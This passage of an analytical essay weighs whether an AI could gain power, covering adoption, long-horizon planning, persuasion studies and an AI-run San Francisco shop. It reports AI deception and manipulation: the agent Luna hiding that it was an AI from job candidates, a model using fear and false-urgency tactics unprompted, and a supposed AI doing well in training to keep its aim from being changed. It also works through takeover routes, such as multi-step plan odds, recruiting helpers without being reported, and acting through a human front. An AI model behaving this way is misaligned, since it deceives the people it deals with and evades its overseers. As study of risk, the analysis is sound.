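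Mistakes also limit only the AI that makes them. The more reliable a model becomes, the less reason its owner has to restrict it, and Karnofsky's patient AI would behave perfectly until it controlled a great deal. Some data supports this reply, since people already let agents read their email and buy things for them. But the claim that people will also remove the most important limits, such as those on very large payments, still rests only on an argument about incentives.

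### How quickly institutions adopt AI

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that institutions will slow AI down. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

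Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed anything wrong.

Even people who use AI may not use it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to AI.

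Slow adoption would give people decades to notice and correct problems. That counts against the fifth premise, that people would not stop an AI in time.

But adoption has not been slow everywhere. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown fast, although the data come from a single company that makes the technology. Adoption within AI companies may matter most, since Karnofsky thinks an AI could gain more from influence over the next models than from money or followers.

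In a May 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge another limit to the argument, which is that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use it immediately to write fraudulent emails. Against attackers they rely on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which can be strengthened by, for example, helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems. An AI that stole money, as in Ord's scenario, would be in the attacker's position, so slow adoption would hardly delay it, though it would delay an AI that needed hospitals or ministries to rely on it.

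An AI seeking influence could also use institutions as they are. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, fairly criticise forecasts that advanced AI will break down human institutions, but an AI could gain influence without doing that. Banks already move money for clients they have never met, and courts enforce contracts between strangers. A hospital that might take twenty years to let an AI diagnose patients might still buy from a new supplier next week. This is an argument rather than direct evidence, though Cortés's use of local quarrels in Mexico is a kind of precedent. The argument's weak point is that banks and courts check who they are dealing with, so the AI would probably need a person to act for it.

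Slow change can also be very large. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption may only postpone gradual disempowerment, unless people use the extra years to prevent it.

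Kapoor and Narayanan say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures, which is a large omission for an argument about power.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

An AI that got past these obstacles might still gain less from superior intelligence than the third premise assumes. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that superior thinking helps most with short, well-defined tasks, such as proving a theorem or winning a game of chess. Over longer periods, chance matters more. For example, even a very clever airline founder could not have worked out in 2017 that a pandemic would ground her planes in 2020.

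Weather forecasting shows why it is hard to predict further ahead. Suppose a small error in today's measurements doubles every two days. Halving that error makes the forecast useful for two more days. Gaining twenty more days takes ten halvings, or measurements about a thousand times more accurate. If politics and markets are at all like this, an AI that understood the present far better than anyone else would be able to predict events only a little further ahead.

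Data on company bosses are consistent with the view that intelligence does not easily bring power. Sweden used to test the cognitive ability of most young men when they enlisted in the armed forces. Economists matched the scores with later careers and found that the typical chief executive of a large company had scored higher than about five men in six, about the same as the typical doctor. That is well above average, but millions of people who are just as clever do not run companies.

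The best reply is that an AI could do well over a long period without seeing far ahead. A chess engine looks some moves ahead, improves its position slightly, and then looks again, without calculating to the end of the game. A trading firm that earns 0.1 per cent a day after costs has 28 per cent more money after 250 trading days, without ever trying to predict the next year. Money and contacts are useful in almost any future, so an AI could collect them without knowing which future was coming.

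This is also an argument rather than data. Small advantages add up only while nobody takes them away. A new law or a single scandal can wipe out years of gains, and people tend to become suspicious of someone who keeps winning.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, describes a route to power that needs even less foresight. Suppose an AI happened to acquire a long-term aim during training. It would then have a reason to do well, so that its developers did not change the aim. They would deploy it because it did well, and it would gain access by doing its job. Barak and Edelman's point concerns planning, not motive, so it does not settle whether AI systems acquire such aims.

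### What AI's progress on long tasks shows

Barak and Edelman published their essay in late 2022, when chatbots could lose track of a long conversation. AI agents have since become much better at staying on task. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, but by October 2026 Caplan's agents were booking his train tickets.

In May 2026 Google used a few dozen agents to build an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's account. They said that the "single prompt" that started the work was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or the logs. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents might have copied or memorised existing ones. But the critics accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on certain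 tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

These results rule out the idea that AI can only do short tasks. They are weaker evidence against Barak and Edelman, who argue that superior intelligence brings a smaller advantage over long periods. An operating system takes a long time to write, but a programmer can run each part to see whether it works, and no opponent is trying to break it during construction. Someone who spends five years turning a small business into a political force might not discover a mistake from the first year until the fourth.

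### A plan with ten steps

Suppose an AI has a plan with ten steps and a 90 per cent chance of success at each. If it gets one attempt per step and any failure ruins the plan, its overall chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance at each step, the ten-step plan would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred-step plan about 37 per cent of the time. So cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the AI attempt a plan about ten times as long with similar odds.

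Retries help just as much. If the AI can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, it fails at a step only when both attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so the ten-step plan again succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

The AI could also have several copies of itself attempt the whole plan in parallel. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 per cent. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.

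All of this assumes that failed attempts have no lasting consequences. A programmer whose code crashes can run it again, but an AI that offers a bribe to an honest official may not get to approach another one. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success, and each failure has a chance *q* of exposing the plan and ending it. If the AI can otherwise retry as often as it likes, it completes the step with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*q*).

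| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the plan | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 58% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |

If every failure exposes the plan, unlimited retries don't help the AI. Parallel attempts can even lower its chance of success. If five copies each have a 35 per cent chance and the exposure of one stops them all, they succeed only when none of them fails, which has a probability of 0.35⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The AI would do better to make one attempt, unless a copy could finish before another got caught.

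Some steps are more likely to expose an AI than others. It loses nothing if it applies for freelance work and gets turned down, but it gives itself away if it asks an employee to help it deceive the company and the employee refuses. A careful AI would take as few of the riskier steps as it could. It might also get away with some failures because AI systems make so many ordinary mistakes. A manager who discovered a payment to the wrong account might correct it and carry on.

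### People with AI tools

People could also use AI to plan. Barak and Edelman argue that a person with good AI tools might match an AI acting alone. The tools would do the short, well-defined tasks, where superior thinking helps most, while the person made the long-term decisions, where an autonomous AI would have less of an advantage.

Kapoor and Narayanan see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They accept that chess is an exception, since a person with a chess engine can hardly do better than play its moves, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and they think people are already close to the limit of how accurate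 the forecasts can be.

The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of forecasting, since they evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they count training and tools as part of human ability, so human ability improves as the tools do. This makes their position harder to refute, but it also means that people keep up with AI only as long as they can use and trust it.

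A person who relies on an AI tool has to trust its results, and a misaligned tool could mislead them. People also take time to read and decide, so a competitor that leaves decisions to AI can act sooner. Both points are theoretical, though Anthropic already provides an example of the second by leaving most of the screening of its agents' actions to software.

### What intelligence earns people

If intelligence brought power easily, the cleverest people should have most of it, but Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that they do. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) criticises the argument that superhuman AI systems would have goals, that those goals would probably be bad, and that the systems would then take control of the future. She challenges the last step by questioning whether people have gained great power by ability alone and whether superior ability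 would let AI do the same.

She estimates very roughly that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Only about one person in 44 scores that high, so this is a modest reward for a rare ability. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have a major influence on the world.

Intelligence is only one of the things that help people gain power. Grace also lists money, social standing, allies and visible trustworthiness, and an AI may start with little of any of these. She sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh disadvantages in everything else.

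One reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for comparisons among them to show how much power a superintelligence could gain. Among professional basketball players, height has little effect on scoring, because nearly all of them are tall. But a team of professionals would easily beat a team of ten-year-olds, partly because the professionals are taller. People with an IQ of 130 have much the same kind of brain as everyone else, while a superintelligence might differ from us far more.

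This argument weakens the sceptics' evidence without replacing it. If data on people cannot show what a huge advantage in intelligence would do, they cannot show that it would bring power either. The matches against Leela Chess Zero do involve a larger gap in skill, and the better player often won without a rook, but a chess player never has to convince anyone to obey.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slight change to the argument removes them. Karnofsky's argument from numbers is one such change. People with high IQs compete with one another for the same jobs rather than acting as a group, but a million copies of an AI might act together. If they did, the modest income of each clever person would be a poor guide to what the group could do. Whether copies would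 cooperate is again uncertain.

Grace's point about trust is harder to answer. Suppose a pension fund is choosing between two managers. One is a human with twenty years of results who can go to prison for fraud. The other is an AI that charges a tenth as much but that no court can punish. The trustees have good reason to prefer the human, at least for control of the money, and even more reason if the AI's aims are unclear.

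But an AI can earn trust in ways that a person cannot. If one copy of a model has handled a million tax returns well, customers will probably trust the next copy too, and some will trust it simply because they know the company that made it. The AI could also leave the human manager in his job and write the advice he follows. The trustees would then be relying on the AI's judgement, perhaps without knowing it, but they would still have somebody to sue.

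## Whether AI can change what people believe and do

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have since tested AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the AI clearly won. But these contests involved opinions and small sums of money, and an AI seeking power would need to persuade people to do much more.

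### AI against champion debaters

The largest test comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans or AI tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans for all four experiments before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

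In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. Half of the chats lasted 14 minutes or more. People's answers can drift even without an argument, so a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured every shift against that group.

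| Human persuaders | What helped them | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a tournament of 1,154 | Practice in the tournament, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week to prepare, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Choice of the issues, about eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

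Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each layperson and debater was, and the best scored 4 points below the AI's average.

Some of the rules favoured the AI. The humans could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend or a family doctor might have done better. But an AI would usually also be a stranger on a screen when it first approached somebody.

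*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with a human advocate on a harder subject, whether illegal immigrants in the United States should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Conversations with four leading models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The AI was therefore more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, but the comparison was unequal. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, perhaps 75 to 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could answer objections.

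### Speed and the number of claims

To find out why the AI was winning, Hackenburg and colleagues first gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. They improved by only 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

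An elite debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. An AI that invents facts would apparently lose little persuasiveness, at least within a single conversation with someone who doesn't look anything up.

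The evidence for speed and length is stronger than the evidence for claims, because the experiment changed speed and length directly. Shorter messages contain fewer claims, but also less of everything else. Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to rely on information nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11, but slightly increased Claude's and Grok's.

If an AI's persuasiveness depends on the speed and length of its replies, it has to choose between persuading people as well as it can and passing as a person, because nobody can type 294 words in a second. Participants found the restricted AI more human, but it was then no more persuasive than a coached debater. That is still very persuasive, and although champion debaters are rare, a company can run thousands of copies of a model that argues as well as one.

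### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give and also got larger gifts from those who gave.

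This is partial evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. Giving money away leaves the donor poorer, and the AI was much better than trained people at getting donations. But most donors are glad to have helped children, and the money was a bonus they had received minutes earlier.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI's effect on other actions among 14,779 British adults. Participants who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

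The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, there was practically no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. In the second, the researchers compared eight strategies, and giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting them to sign. The AI did best when it could choose among all the strategies, which included appealing to emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

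Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find sympathisers and give them something to do than to convert its critics. For the same reason, AI's lead over the debaters is weak evidence of how many people it could get to act.

In one task in the first study, participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to generate more money for the organisation. This is about as close as these experiments come to dull work. The AI persuaded participants to click only 2.3 more times on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

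### Manipulative means

An AI can also influence people by frightening, shaming or rushing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements with the model, which had a hidden instruction to push them towards one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A third group read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to the model.

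The researchers counted uses of eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. The second figure matters more here because it shows that a model with a goal will sometimes use such tactics without being told to. But many of these cases were appeals to fear or attacks on the other side, which are common in human politics, and the researchers had given the model its goal.

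More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. The two versions of the model did about equally well on most measures. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but this does not prove that the tactics backfire, because the model may have used them more when people resisted.

The AI's effect depended heavily on the subject. It was strongest on investments, where people were also more likely with the AI than with the cards to stake a real bonus of about a pound or a dollar on their chosen funds. It was weakest on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results also differed between India and the other two countries. A model's success with one subject or population is therefore a poor guide to its success with another, and an AI that depended on many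 kinds of people, from investors to officials, would probably get very uneven results.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants of their debating experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

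It is remarkable that a 15-minute chat still had any effect after so long. But when the researchers gave the donors another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the donors gave.

An AI that wanted to win a vote could hold its conversations in the final week, so it might not matter much that the persuasive effect fades. Fading would matter a great deal if the AI needed someone to keep a secret or look after a building for years. The AI would have to keep persuading that person, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect, strengthen it or only annoy people.

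### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In the experiments above, the researchers arranged the conversations and paid people to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) relied less on such arrangements in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

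The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a referendum on the same question, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 per cent of the votes and the hidden persuasion about 1 per cent.

The main difficulty was finding occasions for the chatbot to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. Most people do not discuss politics with a chatbot. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

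The rarity of the hidden attempts only partly explains why they weren't more persuasive, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded than the rest. The attempts were also brief. A typical one had about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some users still noticed, and those exposed to the hidden attempts were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

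This is the best evidence that laboratory figures overstate how much a chatbot can influence its ordinary users. It does not cover an AI that starts the conversation and has a reason to discuss the subject at length.

### Persuaders who make the first move

Researchers from the University of Zurich had AI join conversations uninvited on ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months, according to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 awards, about one for every 13 comments. In a draft of the results, this was three to six times the human rate, Live Science reported in *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

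The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and Reddit threatened legal action. In *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, 404 Media reports that the university said the results would not be published, so other researchers have had little chance to check them. The users did not know they were in an experiment, which makes it more realistic than a paid survey. But people who post on ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, and they lose nothing by giving an award.

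Romance-baiting scams show that text messages from someone a person has never met can persuade them to do very costly things. The scammer befriends the victim by text over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Humans have sent most of these messages.

AI is taking over some of the work of running scams. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and winning their trust, almost entirely by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

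None of them described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. The gangs also kept the last stage, when the victim hands over the money, for their most experienced people. They have every reason to use AI where it works, so this suggests that AI could not yet handle the final request, or at least that the gangs did not want to risk weeks of preparation to find out. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and the price and quality of the models have changed since.

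Gressel and colleagues also tested how well an AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing that both were human. One was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the human. These percentages represent only about ten people and four people. The gap may also partly reflect differences between the apps the partners recommended, or the choice of human partners, who were university employees with six hours of training and may have struggled to stay interested in a stranger all week.

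The AI in this experiment wrote short messages, made typing errors and waited minutes before replying, so it cannot have won the way AI beat the debaters, through speed and volume. Volunteers praised it as a good listener and sent it most of their messages. AI may have a second advantage, in patience and attention, that shows up over days rather than minutes. Twenty-two people are too few to settle that, but the possibility matters because an AI would most need the people who come to trust it.

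### Warnings and rival persuaders

Participants in a persuasion experiment have little reason to be on their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested the effect of showing some participants a short warning that developers and others can instruct an AI to persuade, and that it may then present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

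A warning of a few sentences halved the effect. Warned participants still had to exchange at least three messages with the AI to complete the study. Outside a study, a suspicious person can stop replying or ask a colleague, which probably protects people better than even very careful reading.

Rival persuaders would also limit what an AI could achieve in public. If one AI moves voters 13 points one way and an equally persuasive AI moves them 13 points back, the two effects cancel out, assuming that they simply add and that everyone hears both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence might then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions their AI argues for.

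But when an AI privately asks a landlord to rent it a building, or a bookkeeper to keep quiet about a payment, nobody else is there to argue against it. Rival campaigns protect an election by cancelling out each other's persuasion, and that protection would be much weaker here unless the person had their own AI adviser and consulted it.

### What a small effect is worth

*Artificial Influence*, a paper from 2023, warned that an AI able to talk to millions of people directly could change mass opinion quickly, because it would not have to wait for the first converts to persuade others. If 20 million voters used the same chatbot and hidden persuasion shifted 1 per cent of them, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, that would be 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close referendum on whether to restrict AI. The 1 per cent figure is uncertain, since the true effect on this measure could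 be zero or nearly 4 per cent. A company or an AI would also have to keep the bias hidden from 20 million people, any of whom could show their conversations to a journalist.

An AI could use votes to get a law changed, but to hide its servers it would need a few people willing to do a great deal for it. The average effect of persuasion is a poor guide to how it would affect those few. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should have made people hard to talk into important actions after a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust, because those who were easily persuaded would have been exploited. It adds that friends and partners probably have much more influence, and that AI could too if people spent enough time with it.

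An AI could also search for the few people who would agree to a risky request. If one person in 10,000 would agree, an AI that asked a million people would find 100 helpers. The other 999,900 would refuse, and if only one in a thousand of them reported the request, there would be about 1,000 reports. Scammers reduce this problem by asking harmless questions first and dropping anyone who seems sceptical or short of money. An AI could do the same and spend far more time on each person, but anyone it misjudged would still know what it had asked and could report it.

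An AI could pay people to run routine errands, so the experiments on persuasion matter most for what money cannot easily buy, such as people's loyalty when the police question them.

### An experiment with costlier requests

Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies of repeated conversations and of decisions with higher stakes. A recruitment trial lasting several months could do both. Researchers would enrol a few thousand people who agreed to join a study in the coming year without knowing its subject or start date. An AI would then approach some of them on behalf of an unfamiliar but harmless cause, and experienced human recruiters would approach the others.

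The requests would become steadily more demanding, starting with a signature, then an evening of the participant's time, then ten hours of tedious unpaid work, and finally a £200 loan that the researchers would secretly guarantee. Half of the participants would receive a warning like Orchinik and Rand's beforehand, and half of each group would have a second AI that argued against every request. The researchers would count how many people agreed at each stage, how many reported the recruiter, and how many were still helping three months later.

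No ethics committee would let the researchers ask for anything illegal or dangerous, so the trial's requests would fall well short of the help an AI evading capture might need. The trial could still show how quickly compliance falls as the requests become more demanding. If the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared as the request grew from a signature to ten hours of work, its success against them would be a poor guide to its ability to recruit people. If it kept its lead among people who had been warned and had an adviser telling them to refuse, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

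## Whether AI can earn money and direct human workers

An AI that can pay people for help has less need to convince them. But it needs an income, and it has to get useful work out of the people it pays. The best evidence on both comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real small businesses and publishes what goes wrong.

### The shop on Union Street

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that the lab gave an AI agent, Luna, a company bank card, internet access and $100,000 to spend, and told it to run a profitable shop there. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Luna runs it through email, a phone line, security cameras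 and the card. Customers pick up a telephone to talk to Luna, and staff mostly text it.

Luna also advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. Its goal was an ordinary business one, but it chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's launch post. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna hired two full-time workers, though Pirate Wires (2026) counted three by August.

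Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs those people and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

| | What Luna did | What Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the look, the stock and the opening hours | Signed the lease |
| Money | Set prices and placed orders | Supplied the $100,000 and the bank card |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed, chose people and drew up rotas | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the wages |
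| Dismissal | Recommended it, after prompting | Prompted the review, approved the result and told the worker |

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff's schedules. When a checkout tool broke, it turned to the people at Andon Labs, whom it calls "the Board". But an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote that Luna still needed people to rubber-stamp its decisions. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as having a checklist.

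Each of these accounts has limits. Luna's post is also publicity for the shop, and it may leave out work by the operators that Luna has no record of. The clerk sees the shop floor but not most of the emails to suppliers. Luna probably does most of the office work, while people do all the physical work and anything that requires a legal signature.

### What the shop earned

Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing the German magazine Der Spiegel, that Luna had just under $62,000 left by September. It had sold 800 items for about $25,000, but its own computing had cost about $26,000, not including what Luna paid for the items.

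If the sales went into the same account, Luna had spent about $63,000, including $37,000 on things other than computing. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage of a little over $19 an hour would cost about $27,000 for four months. The remaining $10,000 would hardly pay for rent, fittings and stock. So Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs from outside Luna's budget, and the shop's real loss is probably larger than the $38,000 drop in the account balance.

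Even with free computing, Luna would have spent about $12,000 more than it took in, though part of that was the one-time cost of opening the shop. The growing population of AIs that Karnofsky describes depends on each copy earning more than it costs to run, but Luna's sales did not cover even its computing costs.

Some of Luna's decisions were odd. It priced a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, although a label underneath gave the normal price as $25. Its original plan was to have no price tags and make customers phone it to ask what anything cost, but the staff put prices on the goods anyway. The SFGate reporter, who was the only customer in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon, tried to buy a soda. The clerk sent him to the telephone, where Luna misheard the brand and told him that it did not sell lollipops.

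Luna had some better ideas. It lets local artists and traders sell tea, pottery and children's books in the shop, and negotiates the terms itself. New shops often lose money in their first months, whoever manages them. Without a similar shop run by a person, nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from Luna's decisions and how much from opening a gift shop on an expensive street.

### The first dismissal

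Six days before it hired anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and more to dismissal. Luna then forgot the handbook. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report.

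The employee also tested other limits. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes a trip to buy snacks with the company card. Luna first agreed, then withdrew permission, and the employee went anyway. When the employee announced a second trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Even then, Luna recommended only a warning, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* points out. The Andon employee replied that the worker had already received warnings. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, offering a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. It also advised delivering the news in a conversation. People at the lab reviewed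 the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

Luna, the AI boss, recommended a warning for a worker after one human prompt and dismissal after the next. Andon Labs announced the firing as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, but this gives Luna too much credit because its recommendations followed human prompts. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

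Andon Labs then replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. So current models can make a hard decision about a person once someone shows them the record. Luna's difficulty was that it did not check the record unprompted.

Luna was no stricter in vetting the replacement. The candidate had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then insisted on at least one reference, and the candidate was not hired because nobody could get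 one.

Luna was an easy boss in other ways. It allowed days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. One worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Another said Luna was a decent manager and praised its flexibility, but he sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor empty. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

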